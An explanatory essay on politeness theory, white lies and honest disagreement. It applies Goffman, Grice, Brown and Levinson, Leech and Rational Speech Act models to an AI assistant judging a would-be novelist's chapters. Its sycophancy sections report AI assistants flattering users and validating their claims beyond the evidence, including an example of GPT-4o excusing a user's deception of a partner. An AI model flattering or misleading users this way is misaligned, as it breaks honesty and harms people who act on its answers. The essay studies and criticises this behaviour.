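# Politeness, white lies and honest disagreement in AI assistants

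## What do face, politeness and sycophancy mean?

Linguists and sociologists use "politeness" to mean the ways people look after one another's feelings and self-image while they talk. It includes greetings and thanks, as well as much of what people do when they disagree, such as hedging, praising something first, leaving out the worst part and sometimes telling a small lie. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have many of the same habits. They learned to write from human text, and their developers then trained them on people's opinions of their answers. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees with its user or flatters them beyond what the facts support. The question of how much human politeness an assistant can keep while staying honest is new, but most of the ideas that help with it come from older work on face, conversation and lying.

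Consider a user who shows an assistant the first chapters of a novel, says they will leave their job to write, and asks "Is it good?" The assistant judges the chapters weak. The descriptions of places are vivid, but the story barely moves and the characters all sound alike. At least five replies are open to it:

- a blunt verdict: "No. The story doesn't move and the characters all sound the same."
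- a hedged verdict: "It may not be quite there yet, and some readers might find the opening a little slow."
- true praise of parts: "Your descriptions of places are vivid."
- silence on the weakness: some friendly talk about how novelists organise their working day, and no verdict at all.
- false praise: "It's wonderful. Publishers will fight over this."

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, and the example doesn't assume either view. "Judges" need only mean that the assistant would call the same chapters weak if they came from a stranger and nothing important depended on the answer. Here, the user has asked about the chapters, but they are about to act on the answer in a way that affects their income.

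### Face and the acts that threaten it

The blunt verdict is accurate and short, but most people would still wince at it. The sociologist Erving Goffman explains why in an essay first published in 1955 and included in *Interaction Ritual* (1967). In any encounter, he argues, a person acts out a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that expresses their view of the situation and of the people in it, especially themselves. Face is the positive social value a person claims through that line. It lasts only as long as the other people present go along with it, so Goffman describes it as "on loan" from society. The would-be novelist who hands over chapters and announces that they are quitting their job is presenting themselves as a promising writer. Someone who gives the blunt verdict is refusing to go along with that line, and the novelist loses face.

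Two rules keep most conversations from reaching that point. People owe themselves some self-respect, and they owe others considerateness, meaning that they should go to certain lengths to save the feelings and face of everyone present. Together, these rules lead everyone to accept everyone else's line for the time being. Goffman calls this a "working" acceptance rather than a real one, since it rests on a willingness to give lip service to judgements that the participants do not share. He does not object to this. Keeping face is normally a condition of getting anything done in a conversation, whatever its purpose, and he compares studying it to studying traffic rules.

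He admits, though, that a tactful person leaves out facts that would contradict another's claims and uses "circumlocutions and deceptions", wording replies so ambiguously that "the others' face is preserved even if their welfare is not". This is much like the novelist's problem. False praise and friendly silence both protect the user's image as a writer during the conversation, but they don't help the user pay the rent.

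Goffman also observes that once a person has presented a line, everyone builds their later responses on it and becomes, in a sense, stuck with it. If the assistant first says the book is wonderful, the user's next questions will be about agents and cover letters, and a frank verdict then will hurt more than it would have at the start.

Being considerate does not require agreement. Goffman points out in a footnote that surface acceptance is compatible with open differences of opinion, provided each side disagrees in a way that still conveys respect for the other. The assistant can tell the user that the chapters are weak and still treat the user as a person whose work deserves a careful reading.

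In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson divided face into positive face, the wish to be approved of and appreciated, and negative face, the wish to act freely and not be imposed on. A face-threatening act is an utterance that by its nature threatens either. Criticism and disagreement threaten the hearer's positive face because they convey that something about the hearer is wrong or unappealing. Orders, advice and warnings threaten negative face because they press the hearer to do something or not to do it.

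A full answer to the novelist threatens both positive face ("the chapters are weak") and negative face ("keep your job for now"). An assistant could also make only one of these threats. It could praise the book warmly and still urge the user not to resign, or it could give a frank opinion of the chapters and leave the decision about the job to the user. Which is kinder probably depends on which threat the user minds more.

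Brown and Levinson also catalogued the strategies people use to reduce threats to face, and reported striking parallels between unrelated languages. Softening is a convenient word for all of these strategies. It covers any choice of wording, order, emphasis or omission that makes a disagreement less threatening to face. The hedged verdict is the plainest example. False praise goes further because it removes the disagreement altogether.

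### Why politeness seems to break the rules of conversation

Softening looks odd beside the best-known philosophical account of what people are doing when they talk. Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative efforts with some shared purpose. His cooperative principle asks each speaker to contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the exchange. Under it he places four groups of maxims:

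- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Some maxims matter more than others. Grice remarks that a long-winded speaker is criticized less harshly than one who says something they believe is false, and he considers the view that the other maxims apply only once a speaker has met the first maxim of quality.

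Polite speech often breaks the maxims on this list. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) describes it as typically inefficient and underinformative, and sometimes false. In the paper's example, which resembles that of the novel, someone has written a mediocre poem, and the listener can call it bad, call it great, or say that some of the metaphors were tricky to understand. Calling it great breaks the maxim of quality. The remark about metaphors breaks the maxim of quantity, because the poet wanted an assessment and got only part of one. In the novelist's case, staying silent about the weakness and truthfully praising parts of the book fall short in the same way. The hedged verdict also breaks the maxim of manner, because "It may not be quite there yet" is longer and less precise than "it's weak". Yoon and colleagues explain such choices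 as a compromise between informing the listener, being kind to them and looking good oneself.

Some of these breaches are only apparent. Grice's main discovery was that hearers assume a speaker is cooperating, so when the words fall short they look for an unstated message that would make sense of them. He calls such a message an implicature. In his most famous case, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. This seems to break the maxim of quantity, because the teacher must know more and knows that the reader wants more. The only sensible explanation is that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it down, so the reader still learns the teacher's opinion.

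Truthfully praising parts of the novel might work on the novelist in the same way, but this is much less certain. The reader of a reference knows what references are for, and notices when one leaves out the candidate's philosophy. A hopeful beginner who hears that their descriptions are vivid may not notice that anything is missing. In Grice's terms, a speaker flouts a maxim by failing to meet it so blatantly that the hearer can see it and work out why. A speaker who quietly fails to meet a maxim violates it, and is liable to mislead. A speaker can also opt out by making it plain that they will not cooperate as the maxim requires ("my lips are sealed"). If an assistant intends its reply as a transparent hint but the user misses it, the reply can have the same effect as a quiet violation.

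Grice mentions "Be polite" as a further maxim that people normally observe, but leaves it off his list. He wrote the list as if the purpose of talk were the most effective exchange of information, which he concedes is too narrow. His theory therefore treats politeness as another rule that applies alongside the listed maxims, but leaves open what should happen when being polite conflicts with being truthful.

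### Lying, misleading and withholding

Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of a lie, but rough working definitions are enough to sort the replies to the novelist:

- Lying is asserting something one believes false in order to make the hearer believe it.
- Misleading is causing a false belief without asserting anything one believes false.
- Withholding is leaving unsaid something one believes true and relevant to what the hearer wants to know.

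False praise is a lie on this definition. Silence about the weakness is withholding, and so is truthfully praising only some parts of the work. Either can also mislead because, as Grice notes, a speaker can say something true while implicating something false. A user who asks "Is it good?" and hears only about the vivid descriptions may reasonably conclude that the answer was yes. An assistant that openly declined to give a verdict would withhold its opinion without misleading the user about whether it had given one.

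False praise of this kind is better called a prosocial lie, which is a lie meant to benefit someone other than the liar, whatever the stakes. The narrower term white lie means a low-stakes false statement that spares someone's feelings or smooths an interaction, and the stakes are hard to call low when the user's salary is at risk. The same words would be a white lie if the user wrote for pleasure and had no plans to resign.

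### Sycophancy

An assistant's tendency to give pleasant replies comes at least partly from its training. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then collect preference ratings by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which they like better. In the classic version of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate program called a reward model learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the assistant until its answers earn high predicted ratings. The ratings don't show whether people preferred an answer because it was accurate or because it was nice to read. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this training pushes models to satisfy Grice's conversational maxims, but by the standard of user satisfaction when the standard should be evidence. Its argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but Cheng,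 Yu and colleagues (2026) examined datasets of such preferences in *ELEPHANT* and found that they reward sycophantic answers.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define AI sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user asserts, whether the assertion concerns a fact, a judgement or a feeling. They distinguish it from human sycophancy, which is deliberate flattery to get something, such as a promotion or a favour. An assistant's flattery is a by-product of its training data and of what its developers optimised for, so the definition has to rest on behaviour, not motive. Du and colleagues also observe that flattery need not involve any falsehood, because it can work by amplifying partial truths and playing down faults. For example, an assistant could flatter a novelist by writing five paragraphs about the book's vivid descriptions and barely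 mentioning its faults.

Early tests for sycophancy used questions with a right answer. For example, a user says they think Nice is the capital of France, and the tester checks whether the model agrees. "Is it good?" and most requests for advice have no answer key. Cheng and colleagues introduced the term social sycophancy to cover these cases, defining it as excessive preservation of the user's face, in Goffman's sense. In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to keep pretending to be broke to a girlfriend of two years. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replied that it was not, and credited the user with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

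They measure four forms of it. Validation means affirming the user's feelings or perspective ("It takes courage to follow a dream"). Indirectness means giving vague suggestions when clear guidance is needed. Framing means accepting the user's premises without question, such as the novelist's assumption that good opening chapters would be reason enough to resign. Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is, so the novelist and a worried spouse, asking separately, would each be told they were right.

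Cheng and colleagues define the two kinds of face differently from Brown and Levinson. They put affirming the user under positive face and avoiding any challenge to the user under negative face. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of AI advice on romantic relationships, does the same. For Brown and Levinson, telling people they are wrong threatens their positive face, and negative face concerns their freedom to act. An assistant that doesn't mention the weak chapters is therefore protecting the user's negative face under the newer definitions and positive face under the original ones. The original definitions are more useful here because they separate criticism ("your book is weak") from telling the user what to do ("don't quit"). The choice of definitions doesn't affect the measurements, which depend on what a reply contains.

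The harder word in the definition is "excessive". Affirmation means any utterance that supports the hearer's feelings, worth, choices or work. It is often true and often welcome, and Cheng and colleagues say that whether it is appropriate depends heavily on context. For most of their tests they use ordinary people's replies online as a practical baseline, and they leave open what an ideal assistant would do. It is debatable whether strangers online are a good standard of tact. Moral sycophancy avoids much of this difficulty. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) argues that it is the clearest sign of excess, because nobody can favour both opponents in a dispute and keep their moral judgements consistent. A similar check would work for the novel. The user could give the assistant the same chapters twice, once as their own and once as the work of a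 rival they dislike, and see whether its verdict changes.

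## How do people soften disagreement, and does it differ between cultures?

There are dozens of ways to tell the novelist that the chapters are weak, and Brown and Levinson tried to classify such wordings. They published the core of their theory in 1978 and reissued it as a book in 1987, working mainly from three unrelated languages: Tamil in south India, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Chiapas in Mexico), and the English of Britain and the United States. They imagine a speaker who has face, knows that the hearer has it too, and can reason about which words will protect it. This speaker wants to get the message across, do it quickly, and spare the hearer's face, and will soften the message when sparing face matters more than speed.

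### Five ways to deliver a criticism

Brown and Levinson rank the speaker's options from the least cautious to the most. Here is a reply to the novelist for each:

1. Say it baldly. "No. The story barely moves and the characters all sound alike. Keep your job."
2. Use positive politeness, which attends to the hearer's wish for approval. "I can see how much you love these places, and I'd like the story to catch up with them. It barely moves yet, and the characters all sound alike. Shall we start with their voices?"
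3. Use negative politeness, which attends to the hearer's wish to be left free. "I'm sorry, this may not be what you hoped to hear. The story seems to move rather slowly, and the characters sound alike. You might want to keep the job for now, but that's your decision."
4. Go off record, meaning drop a hint. "A lot of novelists needed four or five drafts to find their story. Does your employer offer unpaid leave?"
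5. Say nothing about it. "What a big step! Where do you like to write?"

People speak baldly when something is urgent, when they are busy with a shared task, or when the message is plainly in the hearer's interest ("Your headlights are on!"). A bald speaker gets credit for honesty and is unlikely to be misunderstood, but can seem tactless. Advising the novelist to keep the job is a bit like mentioning the headlights, since it could save the novelist a lot of money. But unlike the remark about headlights, it casts doubt on something the hearer may be proud of.

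Most of the fifteen positive politeness devices in Brown and Levinson's catalogue need no falsehood. A speaker can notice what the hearer cares about, give reasons, make a joke, offer sympathy or treat the problem as a joint project. Other devices invite untruth, such as exaggerating interest or approval. Another is avoiding disagreement, which for Brown and Levinson includes token agreement ("Yes, in places, although..."), pretended agreement, hedged opinions and white lies. White lies therefore have a regular place in the theory, as Terkourafi (2018) points out in *Lying and Politeness*. A third is optimism. "You'll do just fine!" may turn out to be true, but a speaker who has no grounds for it breaks Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence.

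Negative politeness has ten devices, including hedges, apologies, deference, pessimism and general rules ("Publishers like the story to get going early"). These mostly weaken a claim, so they rarely lead anyone to say something false about the book. But they can lead speakers to misstate their own opinion, as when someone who is quite sure that the story is very slow says "It seems a little slow to me."

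Hinting includes understatement, irony, rhetorical questions, vagueness and unfinished sentences. Speakers can hint without saying anything false that the hearer is meant to believe, and they can deny having criticised anything. But the novelist may answer the question about unpaid leave and miss the criticism. Saying nothing also avoids falsehood, but the novelist learns nothing from it.

Outright lies appear mainly under positive politeness, which is only one step more cautious than being blunt, so ranking the strategies by caution does not rank them by honesty.

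### How much softening a criticism calls for

Brown and Levinson propose that speakers choose among the options by estimating the weight of the threat to face:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer. P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, so it changes if the two swap places. R is how serious an imposition the act is in that culture and situation. Brown and Levinson hold that each matters independently of the others.

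Suppose each runs from 1 to 5, and the act is telling the novelist that the chapters are weak. In this version, the novelist manages a team at work.

| Who tells the novelist | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| An employee on the novelist's team | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| A stranger | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The theory predicts only that people move to more cautious options as W rises, so any cut-offs have to be invented. Suppose people are blunt up to 3, use positive politeness from 4 to 6, use negative politeness from 7 to 9, hint from 10 to 12, and keep quiet above that. The friend then chooses warmth, while the employee and the stranger both choose hedges and apologies. The employee has a boss to think of and the stranger doesn't know how the novelist will react, but a single sum can't show that difference. It also doesn't determine the actual words, which Yoon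 and colleagues try to predict with a mathematical model.

Now suppose the novelist mentions the plan to resign. The criticism stings more, so R rises from 3 to 5. The friend moves up to 7 and starts hedging, while the employee and the stranger reach 11 and start hinting. People become vaguer just when the novelist most needs a clear answer, which is a good reason for an assistant not to copy the pattern. The theory describes how people protect face without recommending it, and Brown and Levinson also allow for bluntness in the hearer's interest, which would favor a clearer answer.

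The degree of imposition, R, also depends on whether the speaker has a right or a duty to speak. Criticism from a hired editor is less of an imposition than the same words from a fellow passenger on a train. The novelist asked "Is it good?", which gives the assistant some of the editor's right to criticise.

### Leech's maxims of praise and agreement

Brown and Levinson treat politeness mostly as a way to limit threats to people's face. The British linguist Geoffrey Leech thought it also included making people feel good when nothing had threatened their face. In *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983), he proposed six maxims of politeness to go alongside Grice's maxims of conversation: tact, generosity, approbation, modesty, agreement and sympathy. Approbation means criticizing others as little as possible and praising them as much as possible. Agreement means playing down differences of opinion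 and emphasizing common ground. Leech noticed that people exaggerate their agreement and soften their disagreement by expressing regret or partial agreement. *On the Function of Hedging Devices* quotes this remark in its discussion of sentences beginning with "but".

A speaker who can't honestly give praise can still follow the approbation maxim by saying very little. After a bad karaoke performance, for example, they might say "It sounded like you were enjoying yourself!", which may be true.

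Leech later avoided the word "maxim" because it sounded like a moral command. Leech and Tatiana Larina's *Politeness: West and East* (2014), which Larina published after Leech's death, replaces the six maxims with ten constraints, all under one general strategy. Under this strategy, polite speakers express meanings that place a high value on what belongs to the other person, such as their wants, qualities and opinions, or a low value on what belongs to themselves.

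The constraints can conflict. Advice is generous because it gives the hearer the benefit of the speaker's opinion, but it is also immodest and a little intrusive. Leech and Larina use this to explain why English speakers begin advice with phrases like "If I were you". An assistant faces the same conflict when it has a view on whether the novelist should resign.

Lukewarm agreement can seem impolite. If someone calls a view beautiful, "absolutely gorgeous" is an ordinary polite answer, while "I suppose it's okay" comes close to disagreeing. This makes honest praise harder, because where enthusiasm is customary, "the descriptions are good" may disappoint a writer who expected "stunning", and the speaker is tempted to exaggerate.

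Leech and Larina think that truthfulness limits how far people can exaggerate a compliment, because hearers reject compliments that are too exaggerated as flattery. That seems right for a compliment on a haircut, which the hearer can check in a mirror. But a first-time novelist who hears that publishers will fight over the book may have no way of checking until publishers reject it. In their theory, a calculated compliment can also be as polite as a heartfelt one, so something other than politeness has to rule out false compliments.

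### Do all cultures care about the same kind of face?

People soften disagreement to different degrees in different cultures. English speakers tend to hedge ("I agree, but..."), and Leech and Larina report that Japanese speakers soften even more, while Russians often don't soften at all. In one of their examples, a Russian speaker remarks on the lovely weather and someone replies, "Oh, no. It's so cold!" Even "I categorically disagree" is acceptable in some Russian conversations. An English invitation that adds "please don't worry if you have other plans" can sound insincere to a Russian, because the speaker doesn't seem to want the guest very much. Leech and Larina connect these differences with social distance. Criticism and advice feel less intrusive where people treat one another as close by default, as they say people do in Russia, Greece and Israel. Their evidence is largely collected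 examples and comparative studies, several of them Larina's own, and they warn that generalising about a whole culture is risky.

Brown and Levinson can account for much of this by letting D, P and R take different values in different cultures. A more serious objection is that face, as they define it, is a Western idea. Matsumoto (1988) makes this objection in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, arguing that Japanese speakers care less about protecting a private territory than about their place among other people, and that Brown and Levinson's concept of negative face is foreign to them.

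Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, discusses two well-known examples from Matsumoto. In the first, a Japanese speaker who says "today is Saturday" has to choose a form of the verb "to be" (*da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*) that suits their relation to the hearer. The remark threatens nobody's face, yet the speaker can't avoid marking the relationship. If such markers exist to repair threats to face, practically every Japanese sentence would have to contain a threat, which is hard to believe. The second example is a polite greeting, *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which imposes on the other person by literally asking them to treat the speaker favourably.

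In 1989, the linguist Sachiko Ide distinguished volition, where a speaker chooses a strategy to get a message accepted, from discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), where a speaker follows the forms that rank and situation require. Brown and Levinson's theory is almost entirely about volition. Ide saw politeness as mostly discernment in Japanese and mostly volition in American English.

Pizziconi accepts that Brown and Levinson put too much weight on threats and calculation and too little on norms, but rejects the conclusion that Japanese politeness works on different principles. Japanese speakers also make criticism tentative. They can turn "you're getting carried away" into something like "aren't you getting a bit carried away?", for much the same reason that an English speaker says "I don't think John's plan is good" instead of "John's plan is bad". Pizziconi argues that cultures differ in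 what makes a person lose face and in how openly others must attend to that person's face. *A study of linguistic politeness in Japanese* reaches a similar view from television drama dialogue, though scripted dialogue may not be the best guide to how people talk at home.

Yueguo Gu raised a related objection about Chinese in 1990. Brown and Levinson count offers and invitations as threats to negative face, since they press the hearer to accept and leave them in debt. Gu argued that ordinary Chinese offers don't threaten negative face. Leech and Larina's description of Chinese hospitality fits his argument. A guest may be expected to decline about three times before accepting, so the host has to keep insisting, while British hosts usually stop after the second try. Haugh (2005) observes that most critics who work on languages other than English complain that autonomy is an Anglo-American preoccupation.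 Haugh proposes "place" as a better basic concept for Japanese.

Leech and Larina answer that group and individual values are positions on a scale, and that all polite speakers take some account of both. If the Chinese host and the British one had nothing in common, it would make little sense to call them both polite. I think this reply works, but it leaves rather little that is universal about politeness.

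People everywhere look after one another's standing, but what that requires varies a good deal between cultures. "That's your decision" sounds respectful in the negative-politeness reply, but it might sound cold to someone who expects a friend to insist. Whether an assistant should adapt to such expectations is a separate question.

Cultures also differ in how openly they mark polite untruths. Terkourafi describes Brown and Levinson's finding that Tzeltal speakers use a falsetto voice in formal exchanges, which releases them from responsibility for believing what they say. In the Persian custom of *taarof*, a man walking home with a friend may invite him in even though both know the friend will decline. When an AI assistant writes "It's wonderful" to a novelist, the text has no equivalent of the falsetto to show that the praise should be discounted.

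### Who decides what is polite?

Other critics, including Gino Eelen, Richard Watts and Sara Mills, object to the idea that a researcher can judge how polite a sentence is from its wording alone. *Politeness theory and relational work* (Locher and Watts, 2005) argues that no expression is polite in itself. "Could you lend me your pen?" looks more polite than "Lend me your pen", but a married couple might find both normal. "Oi! Pen!" can be friendly banter, and asking whether someone "would be so very kind as to" lend a pen may well sound sarcastic.

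Locher and Watts divide behaviour into impolite, merely appropriate, polite and over-polite, and let the people in the conversation decide where the boundaries lie. They expect hearers to react to over-polite remarks much as they do to rude ones. On this view, Brown and Levinson's theory describes how people reduce threats to face, and most of the behaviour it covers is appropriate but too ordinary to be called polite. Mills, in *English Politeness and Class*, questions whether anyone can describe "English politeness" as a whole, which also casts doubt on simple comparisons between the English and the Japanese.

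The criticism is partly fair. Adding three apologies to every correction does not make an assistant polite, and some users will find it irritating. But although Locher and Watts say that participants decide what is polite, they prefer not to ask them, because the question might suggest ideas to them. Instead, Locher and Watts interpret five extracts from conversations they took part in. Speakers also have to choose their words before anyone reacts, so they must have some idea of how people usually respond to a phrase. Driscoll (2007) takes a sensible middle position in *What's in an FTA*, arguing that the face-threatening act is still a useful concept, but that the severity of the threat ultimately depends on how the participants respond.

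### Do distance, power and imposition predict what people do?

If rank largely governs Japanese politeness, as Ide argues, then the topic of a conversation should matter less than who is in it. *Applicability of Brown and Levinson's Politeness Theory to a Non-Western Culture* (Kiyama, Tamaoka and Takiura, 2012) tested this with 110 Japanese students. Each student read three scenarios and chose whether to agree with another person's remark, disagree with it or not respond. The researchers varied whether that person was older or younger (P), whether the student knew them well (D), and what the dispute was about (R).

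In one scenario, a co-worker forgets to close a window and rain ruins an expensive restaurant chair. When the co-worker blamed the student, 64% disagreed, and neither age nor familiarity made a significant difference. When the co-worker apologised instead, 51% still disagreed, to spare the co-worker's face. This was not necessarily a lie, since the student in the story could have checked the window too. Age did matter in a scenario where the student was competing with someone to lead a student club. Students tended to support older rivals and oppose younger ones.

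The situation predicted the answers best, followed by whether the other person had been self-critical or self-approving. Age, familiarity and the student's gender had smaller effects that appeared only in some scenarios. This counts against the idea that rank decides everything in Japanese. The results are weaker evidence for the formula, because the study didn't test whether the three factors add up and it measured whether people disagreed, not how they worded it. Ide's argument was mainly about wording. The age gaps between students were also small compared with, for example, the gap between a student and a professor.

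Song (2017), in *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, found something close to the reverse. Among American, East Asian and Latin American participants, the size of the imposition (R) had no statistically significant effect on how much politeness speakers thought a situation required. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, since being wrongly blamed for a ruined chair differs from being asked for a large favour. But they show that R is a loose category, and that researchers can get quite different results depending on what they include in it.

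The effect of power also varies between countries. In *Cultural differences in politeness as a function of status relations*, Moon, Uskul and Weick asked 220 Korean and British people to write an email turning down a request from someone junior or senior. They wanted to test the common assumption that East Asians are simply more polite, for which they considered the evidence mixed. Their design is useful because it specifies whom people are being polite to, which a general claim that one culture is more polite does not.

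### What survives

The formula is best used as a list of things to consider. Distance, power and the seriousness of the act often affect how people speak, but nobody has shown that they simply add together in every culture. The claim that everyone wants the same two kinds of face has weaker support than the formula, at least for negative face.

The catalogue of devices has lasted better. Locher and Watts still use it to describe what speakers can do, though they deny that any device is always polite. It is also the most useful part for an honest assistant. Brown and Levinson list forty devices under positive politeness, negative politeness and hinting, and only a few of them, such as exaggerated approval, pretended agreement and groundless optimism, push a speaker towards saying something false. An assistant could avoid those and still have more than thirty ways to tell the novelist that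 the story doesn't move.

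## Can a softened remark still tell the hearer the truth?

An assistant that softens its criticism but says only true things can still mislead the novelist. "It's not amazing yet" is true of both weak chapters and fairly good ones, so the novelist has to work out which the assistant means. The Rational Speech Act model gives the most exact account of this guesswork. In this mathematical model, speakers choose words by predicting how listeners will interpret them, and listeners interpret those words by considering why a speaker would have chosen them.

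Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025), in *The alignment model of indirect communication*, explain the basic idea with three shapes: a blue cloud, a red cloud and a red circle. If someone says "red", the word literally fits both the red cloud and the red circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one shape, so a thoughtful listener will guess the red cloud.

The novelist can likewise infer that a reader who loved the chapters would have said so. Politeness complicates this inference, because the reader may also be avoiding the word "bad" out of kindness. The novelist has to guess both the reader's opinion and motives from the same few words.

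### Two listeners and two speakers

Yoon and colleagues imagine that Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Their model builds up Ann's answer in four steps.

1. **The literal listener (L₀)** takes words at face value. After hearing a phrase w, this listener gives each possible score s a probability that depends on how well the phrase fits it: L₀(s | w) ∝ fit(w, s) × P(s). The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(s) is how likely the score seemed beforehand.
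2. **The first speaker (S₁)** knows the true score and imagines talking to the literal listener. Informational utility is ln L₀(s | w), the logarithm of the probability that this listener gives to the true score. Social utility is the score this listener expects on average, since people like to hear that their work is good. The number φ (phi), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between informing and pleasing: U₁ = φ × informational utility + (1 − φ) × social utility − cost. Longer phrases cost more.
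3. **The pragmatic listener (L₁)** works backwards from the phrase and guesses the score and the speaker's φ together: L₁(s, φ | w) ∝ S₁(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ). In plain words, Bob wonders whether the poem was good or Ann was just being nice.
4. **The second speaker (S₂)** chooses words for the pragmatic listener, and also cares what that listener will think of her. Presentational utility is ln L₁(φ | w), which is high when the phrase makes Bob believe that Ann has a particular φ. Her total is U₂ = ω₁ × informational + ω₂ × social + ω₃ × presentational − cost, where the three weights ω show how much each goal matters to her.

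In the last step, φ is the balance that Ann wants Bob to see in her, which may differ from her real one. Both speakers choose a phrase with probability proportional to exp(α × U), so they usually, but not always, choose the one with the highest utility, U. A larger α makes the speaker more consistent. One could add a listener who sees through the second speaker, but Yoon and colleagues suspect that people save such reasoning for very special relationships.

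### A worked example

Suppose the novelist's chapters deserve a 1 on a scale from 1 to 3, and the first speaker can call them "bad", "not amazing" or "amazing". The numbers below are invented, and the example ignores the extra effort of saying longer phrases.

| Phrase | Literal listener's belief in scores 1, 2, 3 | Log probability of the true score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.11 | 1.15 |
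| "not amazing" | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | −0.80 | 1.65 |
| "amazing" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | −3.00 | 2.85 |

If φ is 0.4, "not amazing" has a utility of 0.4 × (−0.80) + 0.6 × 1.65 = 0.67. "Bad" is slightly lower at 0.65, and "amazing" is lowest at 0.51. With an α of 10, the speaker would say "not amazing" about half the time, "bad" about 40% of the time and "amazing" about 10% of the time.

The remark with the highest utility is "bad" when φ is above about 0.42, "not amazing" when φ is between about 0.35 and 0.42, and the white lie, "amazing", when φ is lower. The range for "not amazing" is narrow only because of the numbers chosen. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, a 2021 tutorial, describes the same pull towards white lies in general terms, noting that a social term makes speakers more likely to use phrases that suggest something the listener would value.

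The novelist doesn't know the true score, so it also matters what the speaker would have said about better chapters. Here is the phrase with the highest utility in each case:

| Speaker's φ | Chapters deserve 1 | Chapters deserve 2 | Chapters deserve 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | "bad" | "not amazing" | "amazing" |
| 0.4 | "not amazing" | "not amazing" | "amazing" |
| 0.2 | "amazing" | "amazing" | "amazing" |

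If the novelist knows that the speaker's φ is 0.6, and the speaker always picks the best phrase, every phrase reveals the exact score. At 0.4, "not amazing" rules out a 3 but leaves open whether the chapters are weak or middling. At 0.2, the speaker says "amazing" about everything, so the praise contains no information.

Mistakes about φ do more damage. A novelist who thinks a speaker's φ is 0.6 when it is 0.4 will hear "not amazing" and conclude that the chapters deserve a 2. The phrase was true, and the novelist reasoned correctly from a wrong idea of how the speaker talks. A softened remark informs the hearer only if they know enough about the speaker to decode it.

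A novelist who considers every value of φ equally likely is in between. After hearing "amazing", they should give a probability of about 59% to a score of 3 and about 21% to each of the other scores. "Bad" leaves no doubt in this example, because no speaker, whatever their φ, would say it about a better chapter.

The model defines kindness rather narrowly. Social utility depends only on what the hearer comes to believe, whether or not that belief is true. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a version that accounted for the future could help explain why it is often nice to be informative. Suppose a novelist who believes the chapters deserve a 3 will resign, and that resigning over weak chapters does harm worth 2 points. Subtracting the expected harm lowers the social utility of "amazing" from 2.85 to 1.05, the same as "bad", while "not amazing" gets 1.45. The white lie is then never the best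 choice, even for a speaker who cares only about kindness.

### Wanting to look kind and honest

The first speaker wants to inform and please the novelist but doesn't mind what the novelist thinks of them. Most people do mind, which changes what they say. In the calculations by Yoon and colleagues, a speaker who wants to look purely honest says "terrible", because nobody trying to be nice would say that. One who wants to look purely kind gives extravagant praise. Only a speaker who wants to look both honest and kind prefers phrases like "not terrible". A flatterer would say something warmer, and someone who only wanted to inform would be more precise, so the listener concludes that the speaker cares about both.

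In the model, a speaker who wants to appear informative would be more negative than one who really is informative. Yoon and colleagues speculate that a group could become overly critical because each member is trying to look frank. An assistant whose developers wanted it to seem candid could have a similar problem, and the novelist would then learn more from its harsh verdicts about the image it projects than about the chapters.

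### What people expected Ann to say

Yoon and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses, then tested the model in an online experiment with 202 people in the United States. Each participant read 12 short scenarios like the one with the poem. Each scenario gave Ann's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to make Bob feel good, to give accurate and informative feedback, or to do both. Participants then chose what Ann would most likely say, picking "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing" from another.

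When the work was poor and Ann wanted to be both kind and informative, participants chose more negated phrases, such as "It wasn't terrible", than when she had only one of those goals. The difference was large compared with when she wanted only to be informative, and smaller compared with when she wanted only to be kind. Participants were not told that Ann wanted to look good, but only the version of the model with utilities for all three goals reproduced their strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when describing the worst work.

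The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices. That figure slightly overstates the model's success, because participants almost never chose some of the phrases and any reasonable model can predict that. A version without social utility explained 96%. The researchers therefore also compared the models using a method that penalises extra flexibility, and the full model was at least 50,000 times better than its nearest rival.

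These are the weights that fitted people's choices best:

| Ann's goal | Informational | Social | Presentational | φ she wants to project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Ann gives the same weight to informing Bob whether she wants only to inform him or also to be kind. When she wants both, she cares a little more about pleasing him and wants to look kinder, as the lower φ shows. If this is right, people who soften a criticism to be both informative and kind are still trying just as hard to convey it.

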